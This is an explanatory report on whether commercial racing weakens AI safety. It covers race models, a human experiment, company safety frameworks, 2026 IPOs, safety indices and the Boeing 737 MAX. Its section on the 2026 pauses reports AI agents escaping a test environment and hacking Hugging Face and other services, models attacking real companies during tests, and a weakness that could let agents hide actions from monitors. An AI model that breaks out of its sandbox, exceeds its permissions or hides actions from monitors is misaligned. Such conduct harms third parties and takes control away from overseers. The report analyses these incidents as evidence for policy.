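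Rivals might even speed up. In Gan's model, a small act of restraint by one of three developers makes the others slow down if the prize is worth more than three times the business they would keep without it, and speed up if it is worth less. Gan's main case is exactly on the line, so the others ignore small changes. (If every developer published its findings at once, Gan finds, they would all slow to the pace of the common rule, because nobody could get ahead.)

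Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, are more hopeful about restraint. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of them work, explains that if one company can convincingly commit to being slower and safer, its competitors should slow down too. Such a commitment is hard to make convincing, because a company that has promised to go slowly can still gain by secretly speeding up. It may be easier for two developers that can watch and respond to each other over many years, a possibility that Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examine in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*.

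Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also suggest why a company might race towards a technology that it expects to do more harm than good. If a rival causes a catastrophe, the company suffers whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) similarly argues that the race will stop only if developers themselves bear the losses from a catastrophe. This might be why some company leaders ask for rules that apply to everyone while continuing to build. They could sincerely want a slower race and still lose by slowing down alone.

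### Are two rivals worse than ten?

Mattias Polborn has argued both sides of this question. In the 2026 paper, he and his co-authors find that fragmentation makes the race more dangerous. Firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and when there are more firms, more of the industry's total resources go to speed.

This result assumes that total resources are fixed, so splitting the industry leaves each firm with less. But a real newcomer may bring its own investors. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner. With few firms, the extra money can also pay for enough safety research to lower the risk, but above a critical number of firms, it raises the risk. So limiting the number of firms and then funding them generously looks attractive, at least if safety is the only concern.

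Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, came to a very different conclusion: two rivals are the most dangerous number, and adding more makes each of them more careful. In this model, each developer decides how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make it more powerful, but past some unknown point they cause a catastrophe for everybody. A developer gets 0 if it survives without winning, $v$ if it wins and −1 if there is a catastrophe. In an example where the risk rises steadily as restrictions loosen, the chance of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium is

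$$P = \left[1 + \frac{N^2}{N-1} \cdot \frac{1 + v/N}{\alpha v}\right]^{-1},$$

where $\alpha$ measures how much the contest favours the most powerful technology. With $v = 0.1$, the formula gives:

| Developers | $\alpha = 3$ | $\alpha = 30$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 39% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21% |

When a developer has nine rivals instead of one, making its technology slightly more powerful is less likely to turn a loss into a win. But a catastrophe is almost as bad for the developer, since it dies either way. Adding rivals therefore reduces the reward for recklessness more than it reduces the penalty.

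This argument depends mostly on two assumptions. The first is that total risk depends only on the most reckless developer, so ten equally reckless developers are no more dangerous than two. That is reasonable if all their models would become dangerous at the same point, but less so for theft or accidents, which become more likely with each additional developer.

The second is that $v$ is at most 1. A developer with $v = 1$ would be indifferent between surviving without the prize and tossing a coin for victory or catastrophe. Most people would refuse that bet if losing meant extinction, but a company's shareholders can lose only their investment if the disaster doesn't otherwise harm them. Gan's main case corresponds to $v = 3$, where winning adds three times as much to the value of survival as catastrophe would take away.

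The two models are closer than their conclusions suggest. When Gan fixes the hazard per developer, the pressure that the contest puts on each one is proportional to

$$\frac{v(N-1)}{N^2 + vN},$$

and the same expression determines recklessness in Polborn's model. It is largest when $N = 1 + \sqrt{1 + v}$. The worst number of rivals is therefore about two if $v = 0.1$, three if $v = 3$ and five if $v = 15$. Gan and Polborn largely agree about how rivals change a developer's incentives. They disagree about how much developers have to lose, and about whether each new one adds danger of its own.

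### When rivals build similar models

Choi and colleagues asked what happens when two developers' models are likely to have the same flaws. Each developer can release its model now or test it first. Whoever releases first keeps more than half the market if both models turn out to be safe.

Suppose each model has a 20% chance of being unsafe, and the whole market is worth $100 million in each of two periods. Testing would reveal any flaw, so a developer that releases early is taking an unnecessary risk. After allowing for liability, releasing alone in the first period loses it $14 million on average. But the early developer keeps 70% of the market in the second period instead of 50%, which is worth $20 million if the rival's model is also safe. (If the rival's model is unsafe, the developer gets the whole market anyway.)

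Suppose two competing developers' models are each safe 80% of the time, and one developer can spend $14 million to release early and gain a lead worth $20 million if both models are safe. If the models' flaws are independent, both are safe 64% of the time, so the lead is worth $0.64 \times 20 = 12.8$ million dollars on average and the developer waits. If the models always have the same flaws, both are safe 80% of the time, so the lead is worth $16 million on average and the developer releases early. Models from different companies do share many of their mistakes, which is a reason to worry even before anything goes wrong, because similarity can encourage early release.

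Developers may also rush only because they expect others to. With independent flaws, neither developer in this example would release early if it expected the other to wait. If one does release early, the other expects to lose only $7 million by joining it, because the two would share the first-period market and its risks, and to gain $12.8 million by not falling behind. Both may therefore release early, which Choi and colleagues attribute to "fear of missing out".

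Similarity between models can also have the opposite effect. If testing reveals little, a developer may prefer to let its rival release first and see what happens, and it learns most from that release when the two models are alike. Each developer may then wait for the other.

The model gives a reason to doubt that competition always speeds up development, but only for some kinds of harm. It assumes that a developer can stop the damage by withdrawing an unsafe product. That assumption fits a medical AI that gives bad advice, provided somebody notices, but not an AI that has escaped its developer's control. Nor can anyone learn from a rival's mistake if it kills everybody. The model also includes only two developers, so it doesn't show whether a third would encourage more rushing or more waiting.

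### People playing the race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a simple AI race. It analysed the choices of 338 people from 172 pairs, recruited through the website Prolific. Each player ran an imaginary company and chose Safe or Unsafe in every round. Safe moved the company forward one step, while Unsafe moved it one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race ended at a random point after at least five rounds. The leader won 100 points, or the two players split the prize if they were level.

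The winner, or both players after a tie, then risked losing everything they had earned. The risk depended on how often they had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% in different versions of the game.

A tiny lead was enough to win the whole prize. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 points each. If one of them took the lead by choosing Unsafe just once, that player would expect about 99 points, even in the 90% version. But if both always chose Unsafe in that version, they would expect only about 7 points each.

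People were about as careful when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, although the researchers had predicted more caution at 90%. People's general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices either.

The rival's last choice mattered more. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round ($p = 0.002$). For a player who would otherwise have had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe, that raises the chance to about 65%.

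The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step a player was behind was associated with about a third higher odds of choosing Unsafe. This result was barely significant ($p = 0.048$), and not significant ($p = 0.11$) when the analysis left out players' first choices. When the player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the estimated odds fell slightly with each step behind. The researchers planned these analyses after seeing the main results, and they warn against reading the associations as cause and effect.

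The experiment also can't show that competition makes people reckless, because every player had exactly one rival. A fair test would need some players with no rival and others with several. Only the players bore the risk, and online volunteers playing for points may not behave like a company's board. The Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, paid for part of the work.

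*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extended the game to more than two players, but it used language models as the players. The models played more extreme strategies than people do, so they are not good substitutes for human players.

### One, few or many developers

In most of these models, adding a second developer raises the risk more than adding any later one. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe rises by 47 percentage points between one developer and two, but by only 28 between two and four. In Polborn's model, a lone developer would take no risk, because it already has the prize. A real one might be much less careful, since it could still ignore harm to outsiders. It might also have rivals abroad. Governments increasingly see AI development as strategically important, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so merging every American developer into one would not end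 the race with China.

Whether many developers are worse than a few depends partly on the kind of catastrophe. If it would kill everybody, including the people who run the companies, no prize is likely to be worth the risk, and Polborn may be right that more rivals would make each developer more careful. If it would bankrupt the developer but leave its owners otherwise unharmed, more rivals could make each developer more reckless, at least up to a point. Even if each becomes more careful, total risk could still rise because there are more of them. That seems the more likely result for theft, misuse and loss of control, which can start at any one company.

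The models therefore give little support to the claim that concentration makes developers reckless. Splitting three frontier developers into ten would be more likely to increase the danger than reduce it. But the models don't show that three is a safe number either. With only three companies, one outage can affect a large share of users, and the companies can still compete hard enough to cut corners on safety.

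These models also leave out most of what customers can do. A hospital that leaves an unreliable supplier gives every supplier a reason to be careful, but it can leave only if it has another supplier to switch to. This pressure works best against faults that customers notice and suffer from themselves, such as outages, and does much less to prevent an AI model from helping someone build a weapon.

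## Has commercial pressure weakened safety practice at AI companies?

Models of racing can explain why a developer might cut corners, but they can't establish whether any real developer has. That requires evidence that a company did less for safety than before, or dropped a promise that would have made it do more, and that the change followed pressure from rivals, customers or investors. The pressure must also be a more convincing explanation than alternatives such as better testing tools or a rule that proved unworkable. A policy change made while the company was making money is not enough evidence on its own.

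The same standard should apply to good behaviour. A company that postpones something that was going to be late anyway has not given up any profit for safety.

### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), updated in April of that year, sets out which safeguards a model needs based on its capabilities. It allows the company to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had really changed, and would announce the adjustment publicly. It would also check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective".

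Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. Its conditions are weaker than they look. If a rival's model will already help somebody make a weapon, a second such model may add little to the overall risk, so OpenAI could pass its own check fairly easily. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 95% of dangerous requests and the rival's stopped 40%, OpenAI could let its own fall to 50% and still be more protective. A third developer with a similar clause could then cite both companies to justify weakening its own safeguards.

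Still, the clause is only a permission, and it would be evidence of weaker practice only if OpenAI used it. OpenAI promised to announce any such use publicly, so outsiders should know if it happens. The same revision did change existing practice, because OpenAI stopped requiring tests of a model's powers of persuasion before release. It said it would deal with that danger through its terms of use and by monitoring how people used its products. That might have been a commercial decision, but OpenAI might also have thought persuasion less likely than a biological weapon to cause severe harm.

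Anthropic gave up more in February 2026. Its original framework, from September 2023, had promised to pause development if its models advanced beyond its ability to keep them safe. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* (2026) reports that version 3.0 replaced that promise with "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", goals the company publishes and grades itself against. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

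This is the clearest case of competition weakening a safety commitment, because the company itself gave competition as the reason. A company that drops its promise to pause when rivals are close does so when the promise would be most useful, because that is when pausing would be expensive.

It is less clear that profit was to blame. A charity with the same rivals could also have argued that one developer's pause does not make the world safer while all the others continue at full speed. That argument is too strong, since in Gan's model one developer slowing down alone still substantially lowered the chance of catastrophe.

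Tech Trenches sets the policy's history beside Anthropic's value, which was about $4 billion when the company made the promise and $380 billion when it dropped it. Tech Trenches does not claim that one caused the other, and the timing alone doesn't show that, because anything Anthropic did in 2026 would have followed the rise in its value.

An earlier change is harder to attribute to competition. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels and promised to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 under level 3 protections without the detailed "warning sign evaluations" it had promised for level 4. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had replaced the old commitment, and that its current policy did include capability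 thresholds for level 4. The 2023 policy was the first of its kind, and Anthropic may have promised something it later found hard to specify. It was also adding protections at the time, since Opus 4 was its first model to get the level 3 safeguards.

Both companies' frameworks can change again. OpenAI was preparing another version in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). However, OpenAI has published a separate document that ties parts of its safety practice to legal duties in California and the European Union, so it can't drop those parts just because a rival has.

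### Days instead of months

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that some testers had less than a week to examine OpenAI's o3 before its planned release, compared with six months for GPT-4. People familiar with the process blamed competition. OpenAI said automation had made testing more efficient. Its new framework, which The Decoder covered, relies on automated tests supplemented by in-depth reviews.

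If a model misbehaves in 1 run out of 10,000, testers need about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A computer can do those runs overnight, so for faults of this kind, the number of days spent testing is a poor measure of how thorough the test was.

Automation helps less when testers don't yet know what to look for. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. If testers need two months to think of the right test, they won't find the problem in a week, however much computing power OpenAI provides.

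This is probably a case of competition weakening a safety practice, though most of the evidence comes from anonymous sources. OpenAI could help settle the question by publishing how long people spent testing each model and how many dangerous abilities they found each week. If testers were still finding new ones in the last week, the test was too short.

### Who the companies belong to

OpenAI began as a non-profit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm that limited investors' returns, with first-round investors capped at 100 times what they put in. In October 2025 it removed the limit and turned that arm into a public benefit corporation, which has to balance its shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. The non-profit kept control of the board and a stake of about 26%.

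Investors had been pressing OpenAI to restructure. SoftBank had agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, which could have shrunk to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025. The restructuring itself didn't reduce testing or relax a safeguard, and an agreement with California's attorney general gives the non-profit's safety committee the power to stop a release. But the restructuring did change the incentive, because investors now gain from every extra dollar of profit, however much they have already made.

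Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, raising $81.3 billion from the public and another $26 billion from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google's parent and other companies, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). SpaceX, which owns xAI, had listed that June, and Google's parent has been public for two decades. OpenAI is therefore the only one of the four leading developers that is neither listed nor owned by a listed company.

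Ordinary shareholders can't vote out Anthropic's leaders for being too cautious. Its seven founders hold 50.1% of the vote through a single special share, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the company's public purpose could make some investors pay less for its stock, but the shares opened 34% above the offer price.

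The arrangement reduces one kind of commercial pressure on Anthropic, but it also protects the founders from everyone else and gives a very small group the power to make a very large mistake. A Los Angeles Times column, *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), objected that public shareholders have to trust seven people to do the right thing. The trust may not be much of a check either, because the founders and employees together can overrule it, according to the commentator thezvi's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

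Anthropic's prospectus also describes other commercial pressures. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns AI Could Pose 'Existential Risks to Humanity'* reports that competition pushes the company to keep releasing more capable models, and that the returns on its safety research are uncertain. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* quotes a warning that Anthropic's precautions "could slow our capability gains" compared with those of less careful rivals. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old.

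That last figure overstates the cost of delay. Customers move to the newest model when there is one, so the older models would have earned more if Anthropic had released nothing new. How much more depends on what rivals released in the meantime. Prospectuses also try to list every possible danger. John Coffee, a securities-law expert quoted in Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?*, explained that such disclosures limit a company's liability for securities fraud if disaster strikes.

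Anthropic's spending commitments put it under pressure too. It has agreed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within a year. At its third-quarter rate, its revenue would be about $68 billion a year. But it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments before it sold the shares, nearly twice what it owes in that first year. Anthropic needs to keep growing, but it can get through the year without releasing an unsafe model.

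On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. This sounds rather like the promise that the company had dropped nine months earlier, but it has no published threshold that would show when Anthropic had broken it. It also fits awkwardly with the prospectus, where thezvi found that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators even if other companies did not, but would slow down only if the whole industry did. It is too soon after the listing to tell whether the promise or the prospectus will guide the company.

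OpenAI's decision not to list in 2026 is weak evidence of caution. Sam Altman said in September that, given everything happening with safety, this would be an "ill-advised moment to go public". But in June, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) had already reported that the company was considering a delay in the hope of a higher valuation. In November its president, Greg Brockman, said he expected the company to be ready for an IPO in 2027 (TechCentral.ie, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026). Safety might have been one of the reasons for the delay, but OpenAI was reportedly considering much the same timetable for financial reasons before Altman cited safety.

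### The pauses of 2026

The best evidence against the critics is that several developers stopped profitable work in the second half of 2026. The episode began in July, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Fortune, 2026).

| Company | What it stopped or delayed | For how long | What had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
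| OpenAI | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use internet tools | From July; some returned fairly quickly, others needed more changes | Breach of Hugging Face |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Breach of Hugging Face |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | Breach of Hugging Face |
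| Anthropic | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for the training environments, announced on 31 August | Its models had attacked real companies during tests |
| Meta | A Muse model | Delay disclosed on 15 September | Safety and security concerns, according to Mark Zuckerberg |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, from 20 September to 1 October | A research model gained limited internet access |
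| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved in late September | Poor results in internal safety tests |

These pauses cost money. OpenAI said its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Some of the costs continue after training restarts. SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI's new monitoring used about 20% as much computing equipment as what it monitored. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* reported that, after the September pause, the company also began training frontier models with stored copies of web pages instead of live internet access.

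OpenAI's two training pauses were also short. Together they lasted 25 days, about half the seven weeks that the leading model has typically kept its lead. Neither pause stopped all work. During the August pause, smaller training runs and work on customer products continued, and GPT-6 Astra began to reach customers on 3 September. If a company can pause for two weeks without losing its position, it hasn't yet had to choose between that position and safety.

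Not all rivals slowed down. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's August announcement with Meta's pace. Meta disclosed a delay a month later, but the delay is hard to judge because the public reason for it comes from the company's chief executive.

OpenAI's August pause came after public harm. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. Anthropic's pause also followed real break-ins, which it had disclosed a month earlier. These cases show that the companies will spend money to prevent a repeat of such incidents, but a critic of profit-seeking companies would expect that too, because a company has good commercial reasons to avoid hacking another business.

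The September pause is more impressive, because OpenAI responded to a limited escape during research by stopping work on all its most capable models, not only the one involved. It's still hard to tell how good the repairs were. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported on 22 October that an earlier review of OpenAI's internal systems had found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) says OpenAI told them it had fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. When they reported, OpenAI had already been training again for three weeks. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes OpenAI's own conclusion that it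 had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

GPT-6.1 Astra is the best example of restraint, because OpenAI's own tests led it to hold back a product it could have sold. *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported the decision the week OpenAI made it. But holding the model back may also have made commercial sense. The model did not reliably stay within its permissions, and few businesses would want an agent like that in their computer systems. OpenAI may also have lost only a few months of sales, since thezvi was soon writing about a successor, 6.2 Astra.

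A harder test would be a model that works perfectly for its paying customers but is dangerous to other people. None of the pauses clearly involved such a model.

### Do richer companies score better?

If profit pays for safety, the richest developers should have the best safety records. Two regular comparisons give a rough check. The AI Safety Index comes from the Future of Life Institute, which asks a panel of outside experts to grade companies on their risk assessments, safety frameworks, governance and similar matters. The experts use published documents and the companies' answers to a survey. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run from Stanford University, gives a company up to 100 points, one for each item of information that it discloses about how it builds and releases its models. The editions of December 2025 had seven companies in common:

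| Company | Safety grade | Transparency points |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 46 |
| OpenAI | C+ | 35 |
| Google (DeepMind) | C | 41 |
| DeepSeek | D | 32 |
| Meta | D | 31 |
| xAI | D | 14 |
| Alibaba | D− | 26 |

The three companies with the best safety grades were all at the frontier, but money doesn't explain the ranking. Google and Meta scored worse than Anthropic and OpenAI despite having far larger profits. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had made an annual profit. xAI was also at or near the frontier, and it did badly on both profit and safety. A company's priorities seem to matter more than its wealth, but seven companies are far too few to separate the two effects.

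The most transparent companies were IBM, with 95 points, and Writer, with 72. Neither is a frontier developer, and both sell mainly to businesses, which may well ask for more documents before they buy. The average across all 13 companies in that index fell from 58 in 2024 to 41, and Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. Part of the decline came from a new and more demanding set of questions, so it doesn't prove that companies became that much more secretive.

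A more basic weakness is that both indices mostly measure what companies write down, so a developer that tested its models carefully but published nothing would score badly. A company with excellent documents could also still lose control of an agent. OpenAI had one of the two highest safety grades seven months before its models broke into Hugging Face. The Future of Life Institute also campaigns for slower AI development, though the experts who set the grades are independent of it. Perhaps the most useful result is that no company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of highly capable AI, so the leaders are ahead mainly on easier parts of safety.

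### When safety pays

Commercial pressure can also make companies more careful. Anthropic's prospectus warned that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand and business, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from two customers, neither tied to a long contract, so it could quickly lose substantial revenue if one of them lost confidence in Claude.

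Lawsuits may add to the pressure. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) mentions one in which advocacy organisations accuse Anthropic and other developers of knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm. The accusation is unproven, but even an unsuccessful lawsuit costs money and takes up attention.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* explains why these rewards cover some accidents much better than others. Cristian Trout, who wrote the paper, works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so he has an interest in the answer, but his argument draws on a large economic literature about ordinary products. He distinguishes accidents that hurt a company's customers from accidents that hurt other people.

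When customers are the ones at risk, safety is part of the product's quality. A hospital will pay more for a model that misses fewer tumours, so suppliers can compete on safety. This works less well if the hospital can't tell which model is safer. Reputation can partly make up for that, but Trout cites research in which reputation becomes less effective as more firms compete or their products become more alike. This is a point in favour of concentration, at least for accidents that harm customers.

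Safety research has a similar problem because most of its cost comes up front. In an invented example, a research programme costs $100 million and makes each answer worth a tenth of a cent more to customers. A company that answers 200 billion queries earns $200 million from it. If four equal rivals share those queries, each earns only $50 million, so none will pay for the programme alone. They could split the cost, but each would prefer to let the other three pay and then read the published results. But if customers switch easily between very similar products, a company may spend heavily on a visible safety improvement to take its rivals' customers.

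None of this helps people who are not customers. When a model hurts outsiders, its developer mainly risks liability and damage to its reputation, and liability can't take more from shareholders than their shares are worth. At the offer price, Anthropic's shares were worth about $1.1 trillion. If one of its models did $10 trillion of damage, the shareholders could lose at most about a ninth of that.

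Trout describes a "survival motive", which can make a company take more care than liability alone would suggest, because an accident that bankrupts it also destroys its future profits. But a company that is more likely to go bankrupt from poor sales than from an accident may take less care, because spending on safety makes that kind of bankruptcy more likely. A rich company with a secure market therefore has more reason to be careful than a struggling one. This supports Vipra and Korinek's preference for a responsible monopoly when competition is cutting into safety, but the incentive is limited because shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, whether an accident causes $10 trillion in damage or kills everyone.

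Trout proposes compulsory insurance against catastrophes, ideally from a single specialised insurer that covers a few major developers. Insurance can create moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear part of the loss. But an insurer that would have to pay for a catastrophe has a reason to inspect its clients, and one that covers all the rivals has no stake in which of them wins the race. The insurer would still have to price cover for a kind of disaster that has never happened.

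Pollution is a useful comparison because, as with harm from AI, the victims are often outside the company. Trout cites a 1986 study by Farber and Martin, which found that companies in more concentrated industries invested more in controlling pollution. Later research contradicted it, and Trout concludes that there is too little evidence to be confident either way.

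## What do aviation, nuclear power and banking show about profit and safety?

AI companies have too short a record to settle whether profit makes them careless, but older industries have decades of accidents to study. Aviation is a useful first comparison because two companies, Boeing and Airbus, make nearly all the world's large passenger jets. The industry has one of the best-known cases of commercial pressure leading to deaths, but also one of the best safety records of any industry.

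### The 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX jets crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The fullest account is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure after an 18-month investigation.

In December 2010, Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its short-haul jet with new engines that were expected to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15%. A month later, the head of Boeing's airliner business told employees that Boeing would probably respond by building a completely new plane towards the end of the decade. That spring, American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than ten years, warned that it was about to order hundreds of Airbus jets. By August, Boeing had decided to put new engines on its existing 737 instead. One analyst estimated that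 this would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new plane.

The path from that decision to the crashes went roughly like this:

1. The new engines were larger and sat in a different position, which made the plane less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots.
2. The plane had two sensors that measured its angle to the oncoming air, but Boeing let MCAS act on a reading from only one.
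3. Boeing wanted pilots of the older 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million a plane if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required such training.
4. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. The investigators found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA.
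5. In 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to more certification work and more training.
6. In March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a redesign that made MCAS more powerful at low speed. Hours later, the FAA agreed to let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed to this did not know about the redesign.

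In both crashes, a faulty sensor set off MCAS again and again until the pilots lost control.

The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing, where some employees, known as authorised representatives, checked designs on the agency's behalf. At least four of them knew about the 10-second test, and none reported it. One representative asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing delivered the plane with that weakness. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they perceived "undue pressure".

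After the first MAX crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix to MCAS there could be 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. It did not ground the MAX until 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash, by which time China, the European Union and Canada had already done so.

Republicans on the same House committee said in a statement printed by AJOT that the FAA had followed its certification process, and that the assumptions behind it needed re-evaluation. According to HSToday, the transport department's inspector general also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but criticised the FAA's guidance. Neither account really contradicts the Democrats, who also pointed out that the plane had complied with the rules. That compliance makes the case more worrying, because an inspector who checked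 only for broken rules would have found little wrong. Congress changed the rules in December 2020, in a law that the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation helped to draft.

### Two makers, or a race between them?

Competition explains most of the hurry. Without the A320neo, Boeing would have had no reason to abandon, within a few months, its plan for a new plane. A monopolist might have kept selling the old 737, which burned more fuel but had no MCAS.

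A third competitor would not necessarily have made the MAX safer. In the early 1970s, three American companies made large jets, and McDonnell Douglas was racing Lockheed to sell very similar ones. In 1972, a cargo door blew off a McDonnell Douglas DC-10 over Ontario, though the crew landed safely. The FAA let the company arrange repairs informally instead of ordering them. Two years later, the same kind of door failed on a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, and 346 people died.

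Having only two makers mattered more afterwards, when customers might have punished Boeing by leaving. At the end of 2023, Airbus had about 8,600 planes on order and had delivered 735 that year, so its backlog was nearly twelve years of work at that rate. In January 2024, a panel blew out of another MAX in flight because workers at Boeing's factory had not put back four bolts. An airline that wanted to switch to Airbus would have had to wait behind the existing orders. Competition from a single strong rival had made Boeing rush in 2011, but it did not give customers a quick way to leave.

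Customers were also part of the problem. Southwest's contract could have cost Boeing up to about $391 million if the FAA had required simulator training, because the airline had 200 firm orders and options on another 191. Southwest wanted a plane that was cheap to introduce, and its passengers had no way to know what training their pilots had missed.

Boeing's behaviour looks bad even as a way of making money. In early 2020, it expected the grounding to cost it more than $18 billion. If avoiding simulator training saved $391 million, the gamble was worthwhile only if it raised the chance of such a grounding by less than

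$$\frac{0.391}{18} \approx 2.2\%.$$

This leaves out sales that Boeing might have lost to Airbus by requiring more training, and simulator training alone might not have prevented the crashes. But Boeing also took other risks to save money on the same plane, by using one sensor for MCAS and keeping the system out of the manual.

The savings came well before the losses, and that timing probably matters more than the exact percentage. After the MAX's first flight in 2016, Boeing rewarded the plane's chief engineer with restricted stock options for keeping to the schedule. By the time of the first crash, he was working on a different plane. Even when a company has a strong interest in avoiding disasters, its managers can have a stronger interest in meeting this year's deadline.

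### The same industry's safety record

Barnett and Reig Torres (2024), in *Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?*, calculated the chance worldwide that a passenger boarding a flight would die in a crash or an attack. It was about 1 in 350,000 between 1968 and 1977, and about 1 in 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. The second period includes both Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

Flying became about 39 times safer while the number of large passenger jet manufacturers fell. Lockheed stopped making passenger jets in the 1980s, and Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997. This shows that an industry with two large manufacturers can be extremely safe. It doesn't prove that having fewer manufacturers helped, because engines, navigation and training all improved in the same decades.

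Three institutions deserve much of the credit. The first is independent investigation. International rules require governments to investigate serious accidents to prevent future ones, not to assign blame, and investigators normally publish what they find. Neither the manufacturer nor the airline can end the investigation. The FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2022) shows that many outsiders may join in after a disaster, with entries for a special committee's review of certification and an audit that the transport secretary ordered nine days after the second MAX crash.

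Boeing and Airbus must both get their planes certified before airlines can fly them, so neither can gain a year on the other by skipping certification. The Boeing 737 MAX showed how much this protection depends on the regulator doing the checks itself, or at least knowing what the company's own checkers know.

The third institution, shared data about near misses, grew out of a crash. In October 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction and narrowly missed a ridge. United warned its own pilots but not other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the ridge, killing all 92 people on board. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system to which any pilot can report such mistakes. The FAA usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it promptly.

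The crew of the first MAX to crash had not been told about a near miss on the same plane the day before. MCAS had forced the nose down, and a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told that day's pilots how to switch off the motor it was using. Their captain recorded several warning messages in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches that had saved the flight. Without that information, the next crew fought MCAS more than 20 times before the plane crashed.

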